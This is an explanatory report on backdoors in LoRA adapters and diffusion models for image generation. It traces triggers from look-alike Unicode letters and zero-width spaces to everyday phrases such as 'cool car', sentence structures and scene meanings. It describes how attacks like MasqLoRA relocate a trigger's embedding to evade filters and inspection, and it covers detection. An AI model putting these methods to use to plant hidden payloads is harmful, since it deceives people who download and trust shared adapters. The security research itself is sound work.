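# Backdoors in LoRA adapters for image generation, and why ordinary-word triggers escape inspection

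## How image adapters work and what a backdoor in one is

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file that changes what an image-generation model draws. Someone who wants pictures in a certain ink style, or of a certain cartoon character, downloads an adapter for it from a sharing site such as Civitai or Hugging Face and loads it on top of a base model, which is a full image-generation model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Anyone with a consumer graphics card can make and upload an adapter. An adapter can do what its page advertises and also carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the page never mentions, usually a word or phrase in the prompt. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers moved from using strange characters as the condition to using everyday words, which are much harder to spot.

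### From prompt to picture

To process the prompt "a photo of a car", the software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A network called the text encoder then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a pretrained text encoder named CLIP, which produces 768 numbers per token. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, according to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025). The embedding of each token also depends on the words before it, so "car" has slightly different embeddings in "red car" and "toy car".

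Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), which saves computing time by working on a compressed grid of numbers instead of pixels. The grid starts as random noise. At each step, a network called the U-Net estimates which part of the grid is noise, and the software removes some of it. After a few dozen steps, a decoder expands the grid into an image. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different image, so experiments on backdoors have to count results over many images.

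The prompt steers this process through cross-attention, a type of layer that recurs inside the U-Net. Rombach and colleagues write it as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each position in the partly denoised image supplies a query, a row of Q. Each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value, which the layer computes by multiplying the token's embedding by the weight matrices W_K and W_V. The product QKᵀ scores how well each position matches each token, and dividing by the square root of d, the length of a query, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. Where the match with "car" is strong, the value computed from "car" dominates, and the region fills with car-like features. The system computes the text embeddings beforehand, as *Generative Models*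 (2026) describes, so how the text encoder represents a word affects the whole denoising run.

A word can therefore acquire a new meaning in two places. A change to the text encoder alters the word's embedding before the U-Net receives it. A change to W_K or W_V leaves the embedding alone but alters what the U-Net computes from it. Stable Diffusion has about 860 million parameters in the U-Net and 123 million in the text encoder, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), and an adapter may change either part or both.

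Experiments on backdoored adapters mostly use Stable Diffusion 1.5 or community models based on it. Some also use SDXL, which has a U-Net three times larger and a second text encoder (Podell, English et al., 2023). Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes text and image tokens together. People make adapters for these models too, but results from U-Net models do not necessarily apply to them.

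### What the adapter file contains

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised the method for language models. Their starting point was a guess that the weight changes a model needs for a new task are simpler than the weights themselves. They leave each original matrix W untouched and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + αBA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, sets how many independent directions the change can have. A reduces an incoming embedding to r numbers, and B expands them into a change in the layer's output. A higher rank lets the adapter learn more but makes the file larger. The scale, α, sets how strongly the change applies. (Hu and colleagues and Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation write the multiplier as α/r; here α stands for the whole multiplier.) Users can usually set a strength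 when they generate a picture, typically between 0, which switches the adapter off, and 1.

Fully retraining a 768 × 768 matrix in CLIP's text encoder means storing 589,824 new numbers. A rank-8 adapter instead stores two smaller matrices, B and A, with 768 × 8 = 6,144 numbers each, or 12,288 in total, which is one forty-eighth of the full matrix. The adapter stores such a pair for every layer it changes. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used for comparison a benign Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapter with about 11 million numbers, roughly 1.3 percent of the base model's 860 million.

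The formula also shows how so small a file can hold a backdoor. At rank 1 the matrix A is a single row of numbers. The more closely a word's embedding lines up with that row, the more the adapter changes the word, and an embedding at right angles to the row gets no change. With a few such directions, an adapter can treat one word very differently from most others. It can't so easily separate two phrases whose embeddings are nearly the same, which is the main technical obstacle to a backdoor triggered by ordinary language.

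Once a user has loaded an adapter, the software can add αBA to W and store the sum. The sum is the same size as W, so generating an image takes no longer than with the base model. Subtracting αBA restores the base model.

### Why adapters circulate so widely

*Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adapters for image models often take up between 2 and 200 megabytes. Hu and colleagues calculated that for GPT-3, a far larger language model, a hundred fully retrained copies would need about 35 terabytes, while one copy and a hundred adapters would fit into 354 gigabytes. Because adapters are so small, a hobbyist can store dozens of styles alongside one base model and swap them in seconds.

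Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (June 2026) provides the best current figure on their share. Its staff sampled 10,000 image-generation checkpoints (saved model files) and identified 7,111 of them, or 71 percent, as LoRA adapters. The sample came from an external site that the post does not name, so the figure does not describe Hugging Face's own collection. In that collection, 20,834 model pages, for language models as well as image models, mention exactly one lightweight training method, and 20,509 of those mention LoRA. Hugging Face calls these estimates imperfect and suggests that LoRA's popularity is partly self-reinforcing, since it came early and has the most tutorials and the widest software support.

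Chen and colleagues report that Civitai trained 868,069 adapters a month, but this much-quoted figure is weaker evidence of volume. It comes from a case study by Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, and it counts adapters that were trained but not necessarily published. Chen and colleagues' own count on the Chinese site LibLib found 261 new uploads for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in one month of summer 2025. Downloads are heavily concentrated on a few adapters, the most popular of which reach hundreds of thousands of downloads and sometimes millions. People choose adapters by their preview pictures, descriptions and ratings, and few have a practical way to examine the numbers inside the files.

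### What counts as a backdoor

*TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) defines a backdoored adapter as one that behaves normally in most cases but produces content of the attacker's choosing, called the payload, when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, the adapter draws a car for "car" and a cat for "cool car". The cat is a harmless stand-in, but other experiments use brand logos, phishing links, and sexual or violent imagery as payloads.

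Platforms use the phrase "trigger word" in a different sense. On Civitai, it means the word listed on an adapter's page for users to type to get the advertised style or character. Here it is called the activation word, to distinguish it from the backdoor trigger. Both can work through the same arithmetic, in which the adapter's numbers produce a strong change for a particular word. The difference is that users know what to expect from the activation word but may type a backdoor trigger without knowing that it is one. An attacker can also combine the two, as in the attack by Lyu and colleagues, where the payload appears when a common adjective accompanies the activation word. People who use the adapter as instructed are therefore the most likely to set it off.

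Several other problems look like backdoors but call for different remedies. A bad adapter might draw extra fingers, or add a famous logo to sports clothing because its training pictures were full of that logo. These faults are unplanned and usually have no clear condition that turns them on or off. However, Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could pass off a planted logo as a random artefact of generation. A single picture is therefore rarely enough to identify a backdoor. A payload that appears reliably with one word and almost never without it is much better evidence.

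A backdoor of the kind described here contains no program code. It is stored as matrices of numbers in the expected format, and it does harm through the pictures the model generates. Malware in a model file, by contrast, is code that runs on the user's computer when software opens the file. Malware scans check for such code, so a clean scan is no evidence that an adapter is free of hidden triggers.

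A moderator can judge an openly harmful adapter by the prohibited content it advertises or shows in its preview pictures. But a backdoored adapter's preview pictures can be accurate examples of the advertised style.

### Four ways to inspect an adapter

The simplest way to inspect an adapter is to read its page, which shows the description, previews, listed activation words and any notice of a platform check. The uploader supplies everything except the notice, and an uploader hiding a backdoor will leave out the trigger.

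A more careful user tries some prompts and looks at the pictures. This works if one of the prompts contains the trigger. CLIP's vocabulary has roughly 49,000 tokens, so a two-token trigger allows more than two billion combinations, and every test picture takes dozens of passes through the U-Net. Ordinary test prompts are somewhat more likely to include a trigger made of everyday words, but a tester who types "car", "red car" and "old car" would still miss a backdoor triggered by "cool car".

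Prompt screening checks each prompt, or the model's response to it, for signs of a trigger while the adapter is in use. Some screening programs examine the cross-attention layers or other internal signals, and others compare the finished images with the prompt or with one another. If screening works, it can stop a payload before anyone receives it. Liu and Zhang stress that screening covers only the prompts people enter, so it cannot establish whether an adapter has a backdoor if nobody types the trigger.

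Weight scanning doesn't require knowing the trigger. The inspector examines the adapter's weights directly and looks for words to which the adapter reacts abnormally. This requires the adapter file, the matching base model and some idea of what harmless adapters look like. The last requirement is difficult to meet because a legitimate activation word can also produce a strong reaction.

### How experiments measure a backdoor

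The attack success rate is the share of images that show the payload when the prompt contains the trigger. Chen and colleagues measure it on prompts with both the trigger and the activation word if ordinary users are meant to hit the trigger by chance, and on prompts with the trigger alone if only the attacker knows it. They generated 500 images per setting, using ten noise patterns for each of 50 captions.

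Both teams used commercial AI models for most of the judging. Lyu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o and had people recheck the images it rejected. On 500 images labelled by people, their automatic judging produced few false alarms and found between 96 and 99 percent of the payloads in three categories, but only 86 percent of the sexual images. Without the human recheck, the automatic count would have understated the success rate for sexual images.

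The accidental activation rate is the share of images generated without the trigger that still show the payload. Chen and colleagues subtract the rate of the unaltered adapter, because harmless adapters sometimes produce the same content. In their brand test, the benign adapter already drew the logo in 2 percent of untriggered images. A low rate means that a moderator who generates a few ordinary pictures will probably notice nothing. However, every accidental rate in their main results is a multiple of 2 percent, as a count over 50 images would give, and zero cases in 50 is still compatible with a true rate of several percent. The definition also leaves out a harm peculiar to everyday triggers. If someone innocently types the trigger word and gets the payload, the activation is accidental for that person, but the experiment counts it as a successful attack.

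Three further measures compare images, mostly to show that an altered adapter still does its advertised job:

- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far one collection of images differs statistically from another; lower means more alike.
- LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) estimates how different two individual images look to a person; lower means more alike.
- CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, by comparing CLIP's embeddings of the two; higher means a better match.

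FID values cannot be compared across experiments because they depend on the reference images and come out higher on small samples. Lyu and colleagues, using 5,000 ordinary images for each payload, report values around 16 for their altered adapters. Chen and colleagues obtained 186 when they compared an unaltered adapter with itself, using the same prompts and different starting noise. A value of 150 would therefore be unremarkable in Chen's experiment, though it would be alarming in Lyu's.

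## From odd characters to everyday phrases as triggers

The first backdoors in text-to-image models were triggered by characters that almost nobody types by accident. By 2026, researchers had built backdoors triggered by plain English sentences. Most of these attacks altered the text encoder or the U-Net of a full base model, and only one of those described below used a LoRA adapter. These attacks are therefore mainly evidence of which triggers a diffusion model can learn. Most of the evidence that ordinary words also work as triggers in adapters dates from 2026.

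### Look-alike letters and invisible characters

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) used look-alike letters as triggers. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, lists the Latin o as U+006F, the Cyrillic o as U+043E and the Greek o as U+03BF. The software works from these numbers, so swapping one o for another produces different tokens even though a reader sees no change. In the example behind the title, a prompt for boats on a lake produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley when a Cyrillic o replaces a Latin one.

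The attack changed only CLIP, the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. For any prompt with the trigger, the altered encoder produces nearly the same embedding as for a sentence of the attacker's choosing, and the U-Net then draws that sentence. A milder version changes only the meaning of the word that contains the trigger, for instance to make the picture black and white while keeping its subject. One encoder could hold 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger character, and clean prompts still yielded nearly normal pictures. With some prompts, parts of the requested scene remained until the team swapped more than one letter.

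A person reading the prompt cannot notice a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one, but a simple program finds it at once. An English word with one Cyrillic letter has almost no innocent explanation, so a filter can reject it or replace the letter with its Latin equivalent, which keeps the backdoor from activating. Struppek and colleagues acknowledged that a scan for non-Latin characters would catch their look-alike letters. They expected it to fail against emojis and acronyms, which their method can also use as triggers and which people type for ordinary reasons.

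Another drawback for an attacker is that ordinary users will not type the odd letter, so someone has to put it into their prompts. Struppek and colleagues suggest an attacker could use a malicious tool that offers to improve prompts, or ready-made prompts that people copy from the internet.

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, chose a character that nobody can see at all. Their attack, BadT2I, uses the zero-width space (U+200B), which takes up no room on the screen but which the text encoder still registers. They left the text encoder alone and retrained the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The success rate depended heavily on the payload:

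- A small picture in the corner of the image appeared in 88.5 to 98.8 percent of triggered images.
- Replacing one object with another worked in 65.8 percent of cases for dogs turned into cats and 73.0 percent for motorbikes turned into bicycles.
- Changing the style of the whole image worked in 60.1 to 75.7 percent.

The object payload also worked with words that were not in the training captions. When the team typed the trigger with "puppy", one such word, the model drew a kitten. The U-Net had evidently learned something about the meaning of the words, and later attacks would exploit meaning in the trigger itself. The zero-width space hides the trigger no better than the Cyrillic o does, because a filter can delete it from an English prompt without changing the user's meaning.

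### Words and phrases that a reader can see

Zhai and colleagues also tried a trigger made of common words, the phrase "I love diffusion". CLIP splits it into four common tokens, "i", "love", "dif" and "fusion". In the first attempt, the payload also appeared when a prompt contained only some of these words. This exposed the basic difficulty with common words, which is that many innocent prompts contain them too. The team then changed the training so that partial phrases had no effect, and the payload appeared only when the full phrase stood at the start of the prompt. They showed this with sample pictures and gave no rates, so the experiment shows only that it is possible to separate the full phrase from its parts.

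*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) introduced a general method for backdooring diffusion models. Some of its experiments used a picture of a stop sign as the trigger. In *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain that, for text-to-image models, the method puts word triggers into a LoRA adapter. When they ran this attack themselves, it succeeded in 99.5 percent of cases.

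In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues used a few images to teach a model that "beautiful car" means a particular Chow Chow dog. They borrowed their methods from personalisation, which people use to teach a model what their own pet or backpack looks like. Personalised models usually rely on an artificial name such as "[V] dog", and a stranger who found "[V]" in a prompt would wonder what it was for. "A photo of a beautiful car on a road" would not raise that question because it contains only ordinary words.

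Textual Inversion, which adds an entry to the text encoder's dictionary and leaves the U-Net unchanged, worked best. Huang and colleagues registered the whole phrase "beautiful car" as a single new token with its own embedding. Whenever the phrase appears in a prompt, the software looks up that embedding and the model draws the dog. "Beautiful" and "car" keep their old embeddings when used separately, so neither word can trigger the payload, and the sample pictures for each look normal.

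The team compared this with DreamBooth, which keeps the existing tokens and retrains the U-Net. The embedding of "[V] car" remains close to that of "car", so the model has to learn two incompatible images for nearly the same embedding, and it sometimes generated the payload and sometimes an ordinary car. Success ranged from 44 to 100 percent depending on the trigger and the payload, against 99 to 100 percent with Textual Inversion. The retrained models also became worse at generating ordinary objects. When prompted for a fridge without any trigger, they produced a recognisable one in only 6 percent of images on average, compared with 94 percent for the clean model, so users would soon abandon such an adapter.

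These rates come from the triggers "[V] car" and "[V] fridge". For "beautiful car", the evidence is sample pictures. Huang and colleagues also compare their 99.3 percent with 69.4 percent for BadT2I, the average of the two object replacements in the original BadT2I experiments. That comparison favours Textual Inversion, but the two teams used different payloads and judged the images differently.

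The attack leaves a clear trace in the file because it adds an entry to the dictionary. Anyone who has the altered dictionary can compare it with CLIP's public original, so Huang and colleagues seem too pessimistic in thinking that defenders would struggle to find the entry among tens of thousands of tokens. An attack that only changes weights adds no entry, but it has to make the existing network distinguish the phrase from its parts. Lyu and colleagues achieved this for "cool car" in their 2026 adapter.

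Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used single everyday words as triggers. In one example the trigger is "cat" in "A mouse and a cat", and others use "hand" and "rider". The payloads included a chessboard and a plain coloured surface. The team trained the backdoor into full models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, and report success rates above 90 percent.

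Ordinary words are harder to turn into triggers than rare characters. A pretrained model was trained on the word "cat" paired with a huge number of cat pictures, and the new meaning has to override that association. Rare characters have almost no established meaning to override, which helps explain why the earliest attacks used them. The advantage of ordinary words is that a phrase like "A mouse and a cat" passes both character filters and lists of suspicious words.

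### Sentence structure as the trigger

All the triggers so far are fixed pieces of text, which a defender can look for by experiment. If rewriting the rest of the prompt hardly changes the picture, some remaining word is probably controlling it. Zhang and colleagues designed their attack, *Trigger without Trace*, to defeat this test. It responds to the grammar of the sentence, regardless of the words used.

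They first counted how often each sentence structure occurs in DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts from real users. They then picked a rare but readable structure in which a noun with a location comes before a verb and a preposition, as in "His dog in the yard barked at the man". Given this sentence, the backdoored model drew the Eiffel Tower lit up at midnight. When the team added or removed a word or changed the word order, the model drew the dog.

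The attack altered the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and succeeded 97.5 percent of the time, averaged over four backdoored models with 100 test prompts each. The success rate exceeded 94 percent for each of four structures of different lengths. The longer structures degraded ordinary images more, possibly because the encoder began to associate unrelated words with the payload.

A filter can't match such a trigger against a list of words, and a reader sees only a grammatical sentence. But Zhang and colleagues observed that prompts for image models consist largely of nouns, with few verbs, and they chose the sentence structure because it is rare. Most users would never write a prompt that way, and those who did could switch the backdoor off by adding one adjective. The attack therefore suits someone who can supply the exact prompt better than someone who wants strangers to trigger it.

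### Meaning as the trigger

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, designing a trigger that still works when the prompt is reworded. (A different team wrote *Customization under Fire*.) The trigger is a scene with a subject, an action, an object and a place, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. "Across the yard, a cat gracefully pursued the butterfly" activates the backdoor, as does a sentence about a kitty in the backyard. A version with emojis in place of the animals' names also worked.

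The attack edits the matrices W_K and W_V in the cross-attention layers, which compute keys and values from the prompt's embeddings. After the edit, the trigger scene gives the keys and values that the original model would have computed for the attacker's prompt. A short calculation explains why this carries over to new wordings. If the embeddings of two prompts y and y′ differ by at most ε, then their keys satisfy

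‖K(y) − K(y′)‖ ≤ ε · ‖W_K‖

where the double bars measure the size of a matrix. The same bound holds for the values with W_V. Two sentences that CLIP places close together therefore also produce similar keys and values, even if they have few words in common.

To test this, the team had GPT-5 write 100 paraphrases that were not used to build the backdoor. All of them activated it in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across five pairs of trigger and payload, the average success rate was 99.9 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6 percent on SDXL. The researchers edited full base models. Adapters often change the same matrices, but the experiment does not establish whether a low-rank change could have the same effect.

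The bound also applies to innocent prompts, since a sentence that mentions a cat in a garden but no butterfly has an embedding close to the trigger's. Chen, Jiang and colleagues found that, without a safeguard, incomplete versions of the trigger produced the payload 77.8 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 80.9 percent on SDXL. When they added a training penalty for any reaction to fragments of the trigger, these accidental activation rates fell to 3.0 and 5.7 percent.

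The low figures probably flatter the attack, because the test prompts came from the same kind of fragments that the penalty covered. A second test used complete sentences in which GPT-5 had altered the scene, and there the rates were higher:

| Missing from the scene | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Place | 17.8% | 30.0% |
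| Any two elements | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Over the four cases with one missing element, this averages about 11 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 20 percent for SDXL. A user who asks for a cat chasing a butterfly without mentioning a garden therefore has a fair chance of getting the payload. Unrelated prompts never produced it.

CLIP's similarity scores do not cleanly separate paraphrases of the trigger from innocent prompts either. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the paraphrases that counted as complete triggers scored between 0.65 and 0.94 for similarity to the original trigger sentences. Innocent prompts without a subject averaged 0.66 and those without an action averaged 0.76, both within that range. The attacker can use a stronger penalty to further limit which prompts activate the backdoor, but at high settings the backdoor also missed some genuine triggers, and on SDXL its success rate fell as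 low as 72.6 percent.

### Training captions that match their pictures

Several of these attacks teach the backdoor with pictures that contradict their captions, such as a dog labelled "beautiful car", and someone checking the training data can notice the mismatch. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) describes what it calls the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models, meaning that each caption fits its picture. The pictures contain nearly invisible noise, and the trigger combines particular synonyms with a particular sentence structure. The attack reportedly has a high success rate and evades mainstream defences, including commercial content filters.

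Matching captions fool people who inspect the training set, which matters most when a developer trains a base model on data from strangers. People who download a LoRA adapter receive only the finished file, and if the uploader trained it alone, nobody else inspects the training data. For most adapters, matching captions therefore add little beyond the trigger itself.

### How the attacks compare

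The table lists the attacks in order, with the part of the system that each one altered.

| Year | Work | Trigger | Altered part | Who could object to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Struppek and colleagues | Look-alike letter, emoji or acronym | Text encoder | A character filter, for look-alike letters |
| 2023 | Zhai and colleagues | Zero-width space | U-Net | A character filter |
| 2023 | *VillanDiffusion* | Words | LoRA adapter | A reader, if the words are odd |
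| 2024 | Huang and colleagues | "Beautiful car" | Dictionary of the text encoder | Nobody who sees only the prompt |
| 2025 | Dai and colleagues | Everyday word in a natural phrase | Full model | Nobody who sees only the prompt |
| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | Rare sentence structure | Text encoder | Nobody who sees only the prompt |
| 2026 | Chen, Jiang and colleagues | Meaning of a scene | Cross-attention in the U-Net | Nobody who sees only the prompt |
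| 2026 | *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks* | Synonyms and structure | Model trained on altered data | Nobody who sees only the prompt |

Success rates are a poor basis for ranking these attacks, because they change when another team repeats the experiment. Zhang and colleagues and Chen, Jiang and colleagues each tested several earlier methods alongside their own. Their results for the look-alike letters were close, at 97.3 and 97.6 percent, but they obtained 99.5 and 90.8 percent for *VillanDiffusion*, and 65.5 and 53.6 percent for BadT2I. The personalisation attack reached only 74.5 percent in the 2026 test, though its inventors reported 99.3 percent.

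The largest disagreement is over sentence structure as a trigger. Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured 66.2 percent, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 97.5. They also found serious damage to ordinary images, with a CLIP score of 15.9 against 26.4 for the clean model, whereas the original experiment found almost none. The 2026 team attributes the damage to the altered text encoder, which also processes every ordinary prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack with look-alike letters also alters the text encoder, yet it scored as well as the clean model in the same comparison. Both teams were promoting their own attacks, and a method can do badly when a rival team tests it without enough tuning.

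### The cost of an ordinary trigger

An ordinary phrase contains nothing for filters or readers to flag, but users will sometimes type it by chance. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger phrase, and 10,000 people each generate 100 pictures with the model. Together they will see the payload about 100 times. If the trigger is instead an English word with a Cyrillic o in it, the expected number is close to zero unless the attacker supplies the prompts. Each unexpected picture gives someone a chance to complain, repeat the prompt and work out which words caused it.

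Whether accidental triggering is a drawback depends on what the attacker wants. Zhai and colleagues describe an attacker who uses the trigger to get sexual images past a content filter. That person knows the trigger and gains nothing when strangers stumble on it, so a rare trigger works better. Huang and colleagues describe a model that shows political or sexual content to unsuspecting users, so the trigger has to be something those users would type.

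Most of the later designs are a compromise that combines common parts into a less common trigger. "Beautiful" and "car" are everyday words, but the backdoor activates only when they appear side by side. Likewise, the cat, the butterfly and the garden activate it only when they share a scene. A tester who tries the parts one at a time will usually see normal pictures, although the leaks in the 2026 measurements show that near misses sometimes reveal the backdoor. If the single word "cat" works as a trigger in most sentences, however, the first user who wants a picture of a cat will discover that something is wrong.

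## The "cool car" adapter: a common adjective as trigger

One of the adapters that Lyu and colleagues built makes Stable Diffusion draw a car for "a photo of a car" but a cat for "a photo of a cool car". Unlike most earlier backdoors with everyday triggers, this one is in a LoRA adapter that also has an advertised use, such as drawing a certain make of car.

Lyu and colleagues, who work at the People's Public Security University of China, call their attack MasqLoRA, short for Masquerade-LoRA. They suggest the payload could be advertising, political propaganda or extremist material.

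Lyu and colleagues' CVPR abstract calls MasqLoRA "the first backdoor attack that leverages the LoRA mechanism". That is too broad, because *VillanDiffusion* had already put text triggers into a LoRA adapter in 2023. The full paper claims only the first systematic framework that uses a separate adapter to deliver the backdoor, which is easier to defend but depends on what counts as systematic. Chen and colleagues, also in 2026, call their own work the first systematic study of supply-chain risks from adapters, and they too cite earlier attacks that used LoRA.

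### Why the two prompts are hard to separate

The simplest way to attempt such a backdoor is to train an ordinary adapter on data that includes the false pairing of "cool car" with cats. Lyu and colleagues tried this for comparison, and it failed. The payload appeared in 5.4 percent of triggered images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9 percent on SDXL.

They call the cause semantic conflict. After each training example, the software slightly adjusts the adapter's numbers so that the model's output for that prompt moves closer to the example picture. An example with "car" pushes the output towards cars, and one with "cool car" pushes it towards cats. Because the embeddings of the two prompts are nearly the same, every adjustment for one also changes the output for the other, and the adjustments work against each other.

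A rank-1 change, the simplest kind of adapter, shows how the difficulty grows as the embeddings get closer. Let h be the embedding of "car" and h′ that of "cool car", both scaled to length 1, and let a be the single row of the matrix A. To leave "car" alone and change "cool car" by one unit, the row must satisfy

a · h = 0 and a · h′ = 1

The shortest row that does so has length 1 / sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. The cosine of this angle, called cosine similarity, is the usual measure of closeness. It is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles. The row's length is 1 for two unrelated words at right angles, 3.2 at a similarity of 0.95, and 7.1 at 0.99. A long row also reacts strongly to any other prompt that differs from "car" in the same direction, which probably includes many prompts with the word "cool".

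A real adapter changes many layers and handles several tokens at once, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show that even a very small file can hold the distinction. Learning it through ordinary training is harder. Lyu and colleagues compare a low-rank update to a low-pass filter, which lets gradual changes through and removes sudden ones. An adapter easily learns to make all cars look sleeker, but it struggles to learn an abrupt switch between two neighbouring prompts.

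The low rank is probably not the whole explanation, because the full U-Net that Huang and colleagues retrained for "[V] car" also sometimes produced the payload and sometimes an ordinary car. The closeness of the embeddings seems to cause this inconsistency with or without a limit on rank.

The failed adapters also behaved consistently, omitting the payload in about 95 percent of images, whereas Lyu and colleagues expect conflicting corrections to make the results highly random. The researchers also measured how closely each triggered image matched a description of the payload and divided this by how closely it matched a description of the car. The ratio was about 0.7, so the images were on average closer to the car. The base model already associates the word with cars and the benign examples reinforce this, which may be why the images usually showed the car instead of the payload.

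### Moving the trigger's embedding

MasqLoRA removes the conflict by giving the two prompts different places in the space of embeddings. Write T for the original text encoder and T′ for the encoder with the adapter loaded. The attack aims for

T′("cool car") ≈ T("cat")

while T′("car") stays close to T("car"). The U-Net then receives nearly the same input for "cool car" as it would for "cat", and the base model can already draw cats. Nothing has to learn two different pictures for nearly the same embedding any more. The adapter changes both the text encoder and the U-Net, but this relocation happens in the text encoder.

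Struppek and colleagues used the same principle for their look-alike letters. MasqLoRA has to override the established meaning of "cool" next to "car" using far fewer parameters than a full text encoder has.

The text encoder is probably a better place for the separation than the U-Net because "cool" enters the encoder as a separate token, and the encoder's layers then blend it with the noun. A change in an early layer can therefore act on "cool" before the two are blended, whereas the U-Net receives embeddings in which they already are.

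When the team moved the trigger's embedding farther than necessary, plain "car" prompts began to produce cats as well, and the quality of ordinary images fell. When they didn't move it at all, the success rate was low. The attack therefore works only within a range, and an adapter outside that range would either fail or be exposed by an ordinary prompt.

### Success rates and ordinary pictures

The main experiment used three payloads, a cat, a dog and a plane. For each one, the team generated 5,000 images from "a photo of a car" and 5,000 from "a photo of a cool car". Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the triggered images showed the payload. The table gives averages over the three payloads. The CLIP score, FID and LPIPS are computed on the untriggered images, and FID and LPIPS use a benign adapter as the reference.

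| Base model | Adapter | Attack success rate | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS | Numbers in the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Benign | 0% | 32.36 | – | – | 11 million |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Ordinary training on poisoned data | 5.4% | 32.26 | 15.54 | 0.117 | 15 million |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | MasqLoRA | 99.8% | 31.42 | 15.97 | 0.118 | 28 million |
| SDXL | Benign | 0% | 32.61 | – | – | 140 million |
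| SDXL | Ordinary training on poisoned data | 4.9% | 32.31 | 15.49 | 0.114 | 180 million |
| SDXL | MasqLoRA | 99.6% | 32.01 | 15.79 | 0.117 | 210 million |

A success rate of 99.8 percent means about 30 failures in 15,000 triggered images. High rates were not new, since an earlier attack called EvilEdit, which directly edits a base model's weights, reached 98.3 percent in the same comparison. MasqLoRA's contribution is to put the backdoor in a separate file that people can share and load like any other adapter.

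The ordinary pictures changed very little. To measure LPIPS, the team generated each pair of images from the same prompt and starting noise, once with the benign adapter and once with the altered one. MasqLoRA's value was 0.118, almost the same as the 0.117 for the adapter whose backdoor had failed, so most of the visible difference from the benign adapter seems to come from training a second adapter, not from the working backdoor. The match between picture and prompt fell slightly, by 0.94 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.60 on SDXL.

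All of these quality scores come from one prompt, "a photo of a car", so they don't cover "a red car in the rain" or prompts without a car. Such prompts are worth checking because *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, a study of backdoors in text encoders, found that these backdoors also distort related meanings when the trigger is absent. Standard evaluations of success and image quality don't detect this damage, according to the study.

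Lyu and colleagues also do not report an accidental activation rate. If the adapter produced a cat for "a photo of a car", that image's CLIP score would fall sharply, so the small drop in the average score makes frequent errors unlikely but does not rule out occasional ones. More importantly, the main experiment did not include near misses such as "a nice car" or "a cool jacket", so it does not show whether the trigger is the phrase "cool car" or something broader.

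On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the MasqLoRA adapter has nearly twice as many parameters as the ordinarily trained one in the table, so its greater capacity might account for part of the gain. But the success rate is low without any push on the embedding, which suggests that moving the embedding matters most. The published comparison does not test this directly with adapters of the same size. Size is also little help to an inspector looking for the backdoor, because harmless adapters vary in size far more than this.

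### "High-quality" as a trigger

A second series, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, used adapters advertised as producing an artistic style instead of an object. The six styles included pixel art, oil painting and cyberpunk. The normal prompt had the form "a picture, pixel art style", and the triggered prompt was "a picture, high-quality, pixel art style". Many users add phrases like "high-quality" to every prompt out of habit, hoping for a better picture.

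The team combined each style with six payload categories: nudity, violence, horror, gore, deformity and self-harm. Success rates over the 36 combinations ranged from 75.1 to 88.1 percent and averaged 81 percent. No style or category stood out, and every style averaged between 80 and 83 percent.

These rates are well below the 99.8 percent for objects. Part of the gap may come from the judging, since it is easier to decide whether a picture shows a cat than whether it counts as horror. Lyu and colleagues do not report how often Gemini agreed with people. When Chen and colleagues checked a different AI judge against human labels, it missed 14 percent of the sexual images. If Gemini missed images at a similar rate, the true success rate for some categories could be higher than reported.

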